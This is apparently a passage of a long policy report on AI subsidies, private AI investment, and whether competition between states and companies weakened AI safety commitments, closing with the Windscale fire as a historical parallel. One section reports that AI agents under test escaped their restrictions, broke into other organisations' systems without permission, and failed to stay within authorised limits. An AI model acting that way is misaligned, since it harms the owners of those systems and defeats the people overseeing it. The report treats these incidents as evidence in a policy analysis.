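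He also points out that a market with room for four or five firms has little excess profit to capture. Competing firms pass the subsidy on to foreign customers as lower prices. This seems to describe AI models fairly well, since several American and Chinese laboratories make comparable ones and some give theirs away. It fits lithography machines and the best AI chips much less well, because very few companies can make them.

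Krugman discusses a second argument for subsidies, which is that companies create knowledge that others use without paying. A subsidy for this reason hurts a rival country only if the knowledge stays at home. If followers catch up with the best models within months, a government that pays for research on models is partly paying for its rival's. The case for a strategic subsidy is therefore stronger for chips than for models.

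### Public money

Most of the large public programmes fund chips. The sums below come from *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026), but the total for the American CHIPS Act comes from *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy* (Lin and Zhu, 2025). The figures for the AI pledges of 2025 come from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

| Government | Programme and date | Sum | Status |
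|---|---|---|---|
| China | National chip fund, first phase (2014) | ¥138.7 billion | Committed capital |
| China | Second phase (2019) | ¥204.1 billion | Committed capital |
| China | Third phase (2024) | ¥344 billion | Committed capital |
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | About $280 billion | Authorised for research and chipmaking |
| United States | CHIPS Act grants to Intel | $7.86 billion | Awarded, but Intel has delayed its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030–31 |
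| European Union | Chips Act (2023) | €43 billion | Target for the investment it should attract |
| European Union | Joint projects in microelectronics, batteries and hydrogen | Over €37 billion | Approved state aid |
| European Union | InvestAI (2025) | €20 billion | Announced, for very large AI data centres |
| Germany | Intel factory in Magdeburg | Nearly €10 billion | Pledged, but Intel cancelled the factory in July 2025 |
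| France | Paris AI summit (February 2025) | About €110 billion | Investment pledges |

These sums can't simply be added up or ranked, because none of them measures how much a government has paid out. An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later, a fund's capital may take years to reach companies, and an investment target counts money that a government hopes others will spend. The Intel projects show how far a pledge can be from a working factory. Martín Espejo argues that a chip industry also needs customers, suppliers, trained workers and lasting political support.

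The Chinese state also directs bank lending and favours domestic suppliers in government purchasing. But its spending on semiconductors has produced much weaker results than its support for clean energy, where hundreds of Chinese firms competed fiercely and cut costs.

Many other governments are trying to build or attract an AI industry. Bown (2024) includes Japan among the rich economies that now pursue industrial policy forcefully. Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, lists India and the United Arab Emirates among the states willing to favour their own AI firms or hold back foreign ones. She also describes efforts by Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to attract AI experts and capital.

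### The larger private bill

American companies spend far more than any of these programmes. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists four companies' planned capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. As of October 2026, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in the year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

That makes $720–740 billion in one year. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the capital China has committed to its chip fund since 2014. Not all of this spending is for AI, but most of it went on chips and data-centre sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

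The American government mainly helps by making data centres easier to build and supporting the companies around them, since there is enough private money to buy the data centres themselves. The AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. Phenomenal World reports that the Interior Department also removed protections on public land to speed up mining, and that the Defense Department took a large stake in a rare-earth mine in California and agreed to buy from it for ten years. The government has also taken a stake in Intel (Gulf Today, *National industrial policies can be effective but they carry risks*, 2025).

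The American government also buys AI. Lin and Zhu reproduce figures showing that American public bodies awarded more than $5.2 billion in AI-related contracts between 2013 and 2023, while the next biggest spender among the rich countries compared awarded little more than a tenth as much. The government has also loosened its rules on AI. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI and replaced it with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance".

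Tariffs can work as a hidden subsidy by giving domestic firms a protected market in which to grow. Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, find that the American tariffs of 2025 fall more heavily on strategic goods, such as electronics, than on others. Using a model of world trade, they estimate that the tariffs help American producers of strategic goods at home but reduce their exports.

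Much of this help costs the Treasury little or even raises money. A comparison of national AI budgets therefore understates what the American government does for the industry, and an agreement that limited only subsidies would leave most of this help unrestricted.

### How money turns into speed

Investment on this scale also makes it more expensive to slow down later. While a company that rents computing power by the month can reduce its bill when it pauses, one that has signed up for years of capacity owes the money even if it doesn't need the chips, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the commitments stretch years ahead.

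Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason not to tell investors that it plans to develop its product more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that capital "will not let the companies slow down either".

The largest companies used to pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon had a combined $36.4 billion in free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment. A year later, they had a shortfall of about $45 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Much of that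 would have to come from lenders and shareholders, who expect a return from AI.

But the same investors could force a slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, yet Alphabet's shares fell sharply because of the cost of the expansion. Finance.ua reports that the large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. If lenders became equally worried, they could halt construction faster than most regulators could.

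A compute contract also doesn't have to commit a laboratory to making its models more capable. The laboratory could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, and slow its capability research without breaking the contract. But it can't easily afford a long fall in sales. Commitments like Anthropic's probably make companies more reluctant to delay a profitable product than to limit an experiment, though the two are hard to separate when customers leave for whichever model is best.

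### Whether states react to each other

Governments pass some laws openly in response to a rival. Lin and Zhu describe the CHIPS Act as explicitly motivated by China's growing influence in advanced technology and the need for more reliable supplies. Bown finds that China's industrial policy is one reason rich economies adopt their own.

States also match their allies' subsidies. Martín Espejo calls the American Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy, the strongest catalyst for the EU's turn towards strategic subsidies. Europeans feared that the Act would draw investment to the United States, and within two years the EU had passed laws to support chips, critical minerals and clean technology. Competition for factories is enough to explain this response, without any fear of war.

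It is harder to show that China is reacting to American spending. By Martín Espejo's count, 85% of Chinese subsidy measures in 2009–2016 already covered strategic technologies, compared with 33% of American ones, and China set up the first two phases of its chip fund before the CHIPS Act. The third phase came in 2024, after the American export controls of October 2022. The controls are more likely to have affected its size than its timing. It is slightly larger than the first two phases combined, but the phases came five years apart, so China may have planned a new one for 2024 anyway.

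Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, measures how often China, the EU or the United States subsidises a product within twelve months of another of the three doing so. Between 2009 and 2016, this was true of between a third and two-thirds of subsidies, depending on which governments he compared. After 2020, the share was often above 60–80%. Governments kept adding subsidies while their debts rose, so they weren't simply spending spare money.

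Some of this increase would happen even if governments did not react to each other, so it is weaker evidence of matching than it seems. Suppose that rival subsidies for a product arrive at random, once every two years on average. A new subsidy then has a 39% chance of falling within a year of an earlier one. In Martín Espejo's data, the number of measures that favour domestic firms rose from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to nearly 1,900 in 2022–2024. If rival subsidies became more frequent in the same proportion, the chance would rise to 58% by coincidence. His figures cover only physical goods, so they include chips but not AI models.

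Governments may also be responding to the same events. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, date the recent acceleration in industrial policy to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. In the first two months of the war in the Middle East, governments announced at least 305 industrial policy measures in response. When every country runs short of chips or fuel at once, their subsidies will follow one another closely even if no government is watching its rivals.

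Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *The return of industrial policy in data*, find evidence for several explanations. In their data for 2023, governments were more likely to act in a sector where other governments had acted before. They also find that new measures were correlated with domestic politics and the state of the economy. They call these regressions exploratory. Several of these studies share authors and use the same database, Global Trade Alert, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

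Lin and Zhu provide a more independent check by examining which American companies received federal subsidies between 2010 and 2021. Only about 0.35% of their more than two million yearly firm records show a subsidy. Firms were more likely to receive one if they were in areas exposed to Chinese imports, were in industries prioritised by China's "Made in China 2025" plan, or had lobbying connections to either political party. Firms with military ties were no more likely to get one than others, and elections had little apparent effect.

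This suggests that rivalry and lobbying both influence who gets the money, but it doesn't prove it, because the industries on China's list are mostly advanced ones that Washington might have supported anyway. The data also end before the CHIPS Act.

Researchers disagree about how far American support has shifted towards the contested technologies. By Martín Espejo's count, 76% of American subsidy measures in 2025–2026 covered at least one advanced or military-relevant product, up from 33% in 2009–2016. Rotunno and colleagues estimate the value of subsidies instead and find much less convergence. Worldwide subsidies to strategic sectors rose from about 0.5% of those sectors' output (measured as value added) in 2015 to 1.8% in 2023, mainly because of China. American and European support went more to other sectors, such as farming and minerals.

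The results differ partly because the methods do. Martín Espejo's tally counts a small grant and a huge one equally, and it classes a measure as strategic even if it covers only one strategic product. The estimates by Rotunno and colleagues stop in 2023, only a year after the CHIPS Act. The amount of money is a better guide than the number of measures to whether rivals match each other, and up to 2023 it shows the United States following China only weakly.

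Rotunno and colleagues also estimate the subsidies' long-run effect on trade. If China alone changed its subsidies as it did between 2015 and 2023, its exports of strategic goods would rise by about 12%. If the United States or the EU alone did so, its exports of these goods would rise by about 2%. When every country's subsidies change together, the world ends up poorer because the subsidies cost more than they bring in. The result resembles that of the aircraft example with two subsidies, but the reason is different because firms in this model gain from producing on a larger scale and have no monopoly profits to capture.

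Most of the money spent on AI is private, and none of this explains it. The four American companies increased their capital expenditure by 84% in a year, but there is little sign that they were trying to keep up with China. Phenomenal World put expected Chinese AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion, less than a third of what the four companies were spending. Xi Jinping was trying to cool investment at the time, and many new Chinese data centres stood partly empty. Expected profit and competition with each other explain the companies' spending better than a race between states does. The evidence that states match each other is reasonably good for chips and clean energy, but thin for AI itself.

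### Who benefits from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an arms race with China benefits American AI companies by winning them government support and making regulation look like a threat to the national interest. According to the institute, industry has used this idea since the mid-2010s, including against a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms. OpenAI has since claimed that national security requires copyright law to let companies train AI on protected work.

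Other governments hear a similar message from companies that want to sell to them. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. A country that wants this will probably need to buy many Nvidia chips.

Companies profit from the story of an AI race, but that doesn't make it false. American export controls have closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle, which is hard to explain if the government only wanted to enrich the industry. Lin and Zhu's results also suggest that both lobbying and competition with China affect subsidies. The AI Now Institute itself calls the race a "double-edged sword" for some companies.

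The two motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips. The lobbying persuaded Trump to drop the ban, although security experts and officials from his first administration objected in writing.

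## What has happened to safety during the investment race

Since 2025, governments and AI companies have weakened several safety commitments, often mentioning a competitor as they did. That alone doesn't show that competition was the cause, because a politician who dislikes regulation or a company that wants to release a product can use a rival as an excuse. A case counts as damage from racing only if whoever weakened the safety measure gave a competitive reason, or left documents that reveal one, and there is some reason to think they would have kept the measure without the rival.

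The last condition is the hardest to meet. It is easier to meet if the same people behaved differently when the rival was further behind, or if the new rule depends on what the rival does.

### Governments that point to a foreign rival

Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and signed a replacement three days later, according to GovCIO Media's *Trump Signs AI EO to Reorient Federal Tech Approach*. This removed a safety measure, but it is unclear how much competition with other states motivated the decision. The replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), commits the country to "global AI dominance" but does not mention China. Its stated concerns are barriers to innovation and AI systems with "engineered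 social agendas".

A few days later, on 27 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled investors with a cheap and capable model, David Sacks wrote that this proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes the post as an example of rivalry used to justify deregulation. But the post came after the decision, so it is poor evidence of why Trump made it. Biden had also wanted to beat China, and insisted in his farewell address that America must lead the world in AI, yet he had kept his order in force. The two presidents faced the same rival but disagreed about the order, which suggests that party politics mattered more than the rivalry.

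The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 was openly about competition. It told federal agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back, and to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving it certain funds. But it also supported safety work, calling for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and for research into how models work internally. That summer, warnings that America would lose to China failed to persuade the Senate to keep a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had passed.

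In September 2026, just after several company leaders called for a slowdown in AI, Trump refused on explicitly competitive grounds. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" and reports his claim that his critics want to stop America's progress because it is so far ahead of China. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against emergency legislation.

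However, Trump was refusing a new restraint rather than removing an existing one. He also called the danger a hoax and compared it to global warming, so he would probably have refused even without a Chinese rival. The third condition therefore isn't met.

The European Union delayed its rules for a different mix of reasons. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), an amending law moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, a delay of 16 months for most of the systems concerned. Abiri cites documents from 2025 in which the European Commission aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and looked for ways to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, which would have been a problem even without foreign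 competition. The delayed duties mostly concern everyday uses of AI, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable models, so the delay shows little about whether racing makes those models more dangerous.

### Companies that point to another company

Companies have made their safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company needs before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. A clause added in April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower these safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the other developer has done so, announce the change and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

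The clause is reasonable in that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model. But if every company adopted a similar clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all the others. The clause meets the third condition by design, since it lets OpenAI reduce safeguards only because of a rival. It meets the first less clearly, because it permits OpenAI to cut safeguards but doesn't show that OpenAI has done so.

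Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest case. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change meets all three conditions: Anthropic weakened a commitment, the new policy includes the competitive reason, and Anthropic would return to its old behaviour if its lead were large enough. Leaders in the racing models behave the same way. It is harder to say how much safety was lost, because a promise to pause has no effect until the company reaches the point where it would have to pause.

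OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It also reports that some of the four companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Four similar changes in a short time suggest a common cause. Competition is the obvious candidate, but the companies also watch each other's policies, and all four faced the same new government in Washington.

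There is less evidence on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangers, compared with months for earlier models. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Competition and efficiency could both have shortened testing, and a company that releases smaller updates more often may need less time for each. Companies don't publish testing times in a form that would settle the question.

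Companies sometimes cite competition with other countries, rather than with other companies, when they drop a commitment. In early 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, and its executives wrote of a "global competition" in which democracies should lead. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also given up earlier bans on military work. But defence contracts bring in revenue, so the companies might have dropped these bans even without competition from China. The bans also governed who may use a model and for what, so dropping them isn't evidence that companies test their models less carefully.

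### What has been measured

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic attempt to compare companies. Seven experts grade them on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies, and the institute averages their marks. The institute's two-page summary gives these results:

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
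|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for keeping control of AI that matches or surpasses people. Every company did badly at it.

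Of the eight companies graded twice, four fell, one rose and three stayed the same. This is weak evidence of a decline, because letter grades exaggerate small changes. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. The experts also choose their own weights for the indicators, and half a year is a short time to find a trend.

The index partly measures openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful company that publishes little would score poorly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit a company that makes open models. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents and pauses.

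Three of the companies nearest the frontier have the three best safety scores. The institute had already described a growing gap between them and the rest in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025). If competition for first place were the main influence on safety, we might expect these companies to do worst. They may do better because they have more money for safety staff, or because governments and journalists watch them more closely. Followers may also have more reason to cut corners, as the racing models suggest.

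During the investment boom, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new or updated safety frameworks that were longer and more detailed, as American and European legal deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. A count of safety documents would show an improvement even though companies weakened their pledges to pause over the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

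Companies don't publish comparable figures for how many people work on safety or what share of spending or compute it receives, though these would be the most useful numbers. Gan therefore had to assume a share of 5% for his model. Total investment has risen so quickly that a company could hire many more safety researchers and still devote a smaller share of its resources to safety.

### When companies slowed down

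The companies have also stopped work for safety reasons. In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems without permission, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused most remaining tool-use work on its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of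 GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

No law required these pauses, and they slowed the companies down, so they are good evidence that a company in a race can stop. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, not because a model had reached a danger level fixed in advance. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended. The companies had commercial reasons to pause as well, because a model that breaks into other people's computers is bad for business as well as dangerous to the public.

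In a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also expressed support.

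Some of the companies' own researchers were more alarmed. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier, saying the laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its models are safe, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

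The evaluators were the only part of Amodei's proposal that a company could adopt alone, and they don't slow anything down by themselves. Coordinated pacing needs competitors to agree. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only so far because they feel the need to stay ahead of China. In his account, this limits how much companies could restrain their race with each other.

Sacks replied that the companies should "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He is right that a company can stop its own work, but it may achieve little by stopping alone except to fall behind its competitors, and antitrust law may forbid them to agree on a joint slowdown. Trump also doubted the companies,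 but for a conflicting reason, since he thought the regulation they asked for would bankrupt them rather than protect them.

Altman said he would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The delay could matter more than his support for the essay, because it would temporarily spare OpenAI pressure from public shareholders who want rapid growth.

### Rules and promises in the United States

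Fear of foreign countries can lead a government to restrict AI as well as promote it, and American policy has moved in both directions. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before release, apparently because he was worried about cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That month the government also banned Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June.

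On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats and unauthorised hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
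- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The Accord could make development safer without slowing it. Companies do most of their own safety testing today, so a competent outside auditor with real access would be an improvement. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord provides no penalty if a company's board ignores a serious problem found by an auditor.

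Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, so it is unlikely to recommend slowing down.

The binding American rules come from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most capable models, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fear of China has not led either state to abandon regulation, although OpenAI had told the federal government that state rules could undermine national security and Google had asked it to override them.

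### Safety in China

China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, though American opponents of regulation often describe it as a place where developers face none. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their systems' answers in line with "core socialist values". Abiri reports that Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later approvals were faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

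Chinese regulators have made concessions to industry too. They dropped a plan to license every service in advance and a requirement that AI output always be true. Reuters attributed the softer rules to Beijing's wish to support the industry. That is a competitive motive in a sense, but a government seeking economic growth would have made the same choice without an American rival.

The Chinese government has since added rules for AI that imitates human companions, in force from July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their humanlike agents as a result. Chinese regulators are evidently willing to make companies withdraw products to prevent harms they care about.

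Chinese regulators seem to care most about political content and social order. In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety frameworks, and it gave all three failing grades on existential safety. It criticised the companies for leaving the most serious dangers to the government, but credited Z.ai with some safety research and Alibaba with being more open than its peers about how its models misbehave. Chinese companies may also give regulators unpublished information, which the index would miss.

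A Chinese company faces more checks than an American one before it releases a chatbot, but tells the public less about how it would handle a catastrophic risk. Neither country's rules can simply be ranked above the other's. China does regulate AI, contrary to the claim that American safety rules would hand victory to an unregulated China.

### Whether a country gains by giving up rules

Abiri's paper is the fullest attempt to refute the argument for deregulation on its own terms. The argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. He identifies three premises, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

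The argument first assumes that a country can turn a short burst of speed into a lasting lead. Abiri replies that leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

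The test scores are weaker evidence than they look, because two models that both approach full marks will score close together even if one is much better at harder work. The figures also end in early 2025, though they fit Späth's estimate of how quickly open models catch up. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive. People who expect superintelligence soon believe it would be, so evidence about the size of today's lead won't persuade them.

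The second premise is that safety rules slow development enough to matter. Abiri's evidence against it comes mostly from other industries. When the British financial regulator let companies test products under supervision, authorisation took 40% less time than usual. After reforms gave the American drug regulator fees from companies and fixed deadlines, its median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. On the other side, Abiri cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

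These examples show that good design and enough staff can make regulation much faster, but not that it has no downsides. A ten-month drug review would be a long delay for an AI company, and the British scheme chose which companies to admit. Baidu's six months, the most direct evidence in the paper, suggest that new rules for AI can cause a substantial delay at first.

Abiri warns that racing leads developers to neglect safety, which makes sense only if safety slows them down, but he also argues that safety rules need not slow them down. Both claims can be true if a precaution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone, but much less so when every competitor must take the same precaution. This is a good argument for common rules within a country, but it applies less well between countries, which have no common regulator.

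Abiri rejects the last premise, that being first makes a country safer despite the dangers of a hasty release. He expects unregulated AI to help with cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, and with biological weapons later. If companies build AI that surpasses people, he expects a race to leave those companies without the means to control it. In each case, the danger also reaches the country that won the race.

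Abiri answers three arguments for speed. The first is that democracies should build advanced AI before others do so that it has democratic values. He replies that others can steal or copy a system and remove its safeguards. The second is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. He replies that regulated companies could still give them access, and that researchers with full access to current models haven't solved the safety problem. The third is that a leader keeps its gains in capability while its discoveries about safety help everyone. In response, he points to the treaty against chemical weapons, which banned the weapons but allowed defensive research to continue.

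The ease of copying AI models both supports and weakens the case for strict American rules. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, such rules can't prevent a careless developer elsewhere from releasing a similar system. They can delay that release and make American systems safer, which is worth doing if the first dangerous system is likely to be American. Leaks are a stronger argument for protecting models from theft than for regulating their development in general.

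Defenders of light regulation argue instead that safety doesn't depend on special AI rules. Johnson wants technology companies to take the lead. Trump says the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over them, and he believes winning the race would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Sacks relies on companies' fear of lawsuits.

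The pauses of 2026, when companies stopped profitable work that the government had refused to make them stop, support this reply better than anything its defenders have offered. But lawsuits deter only harms that a court could trace to a company and that the company could survive paying for. Under the same light rules, the same companies also weakened their promises about future dangers, but improved their published frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Voluntary safety measures seem to work best after a visible accident, which is too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

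### Firms and states

The case that racing has damaged safety is stronger for companies than for states. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's clause explicitly make caution depend on competitors, so we don't have to guess at the motive. They show damage to the companies' commitments. We don't know whether the models themselves are less safe than they would have been without the race. We could find out from figures on staff, compute and testing time, but those are missing.

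Politicians mention foreign rivals far more often than companies do, but none of the government decisions clearly depended on the rivalry. Trump's dislike of regulation and his disbelief in the danger explain the American decisions at least as well. The rivalry has probably done more to prevent new rules than to remove old ones. It gives opponents of regulation an argument that is hard to answer in public, and it limits how far even a worried company leader such as Amodei is willing to go.

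An agreement with China would take away that argument, but it would leave Anthropic and OpenAI competing with each other exactly as before.

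## What earlier technology races did to safety

We know more about several older races than about the AI race, because investigators later read the files and questioned the people involved. Some were between states, others between firms or laboratories. People also hurry when they have no rival, so the test of whether a race reduced safety is again whether those in charge would have taken more care without a rival.

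### The Windscale fire

After the Second World War, Britain tried to catch up with the nuclear weapons programmes of the United States and the Soviet Union. Congress had ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and British leaders hoped a bomb of their own would persuade the Americans to resume it. The government built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium. Fans blew air through each graphite core and out of a tall chimney.

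The deadlines affected the reactors from the start. The uranium sat in aluminium cans with cooling fins, and in 1950 engineers realised that the fins absorbed too many neutrons. There was no time to send the cans back to the workshop, so staff trimmed the fins on site. They clipped a million fins by hand in three weeks, according to the official historian, Lorna Arnold (quoted in Lowry 2017). Smaller fins also carry away less heat. After the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, Britain wanted its own hydrogen bomb. Sun describes how this led Windscale to make tritium in reactors designed only to make plutonium.

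Despite the rush, the project kept one precaution, filters at the top of the chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on them after builders had already started on the chimneys. People called the filters "Cockcroft's Folly" until October 1957, when they caught much of the radioactive dust from a burning reactor.

The fire began during a Wigner release, in which staff heated the graphite to let out energy it had stored under neutron bombardment. About 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine escaped, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. The authorities destroyed milk from 200 square miles of countryside. The review *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer in the most exposed group.

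Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, also directed the weapons laboratory that needed Windscale's plutonium. According to the National Archives, the other members of his committee were two outside professors and the deputy director of the Atomic Energy Authority's research centre at Harwell, and the Authority's secretary served as the committee's secretary. The committee interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the published record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It blamed the operators for heating the graphite a second time too soon and too fast, but also found that they lacked suitable instruments and a proper manual.

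Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that MPs had asked for an independent inquiry into the Windscale accident. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told them that the accident had happened during routine maintenance. He kept the full report secret, and it remained secret for decades, according to *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023).

How much of this was due to racing depends partly on what failed first. NEI Magazine reports Arnold's conclusion that it could have been either a uranium cartridge or one making tritium. If it was tritium, the hurry to build a hydrogen bomb was a direct cause. If it was uranium, the weapons programme explains the crude reactors and the lack of instruments, but not the mistake made that day.

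Britain was also hurrying to impress an ally rather than to finish first, so its case only loosely fits the strict definition of a race. Russell finds similar causes behind the Chernobyl disaster of 1986: pressure for fast results, and risks that designers had accepted to save time and money. The Chernobyl power station had no foreign competitor, which suggests that pressure to meet a production target can be as damaging as pressure to beat a rival.

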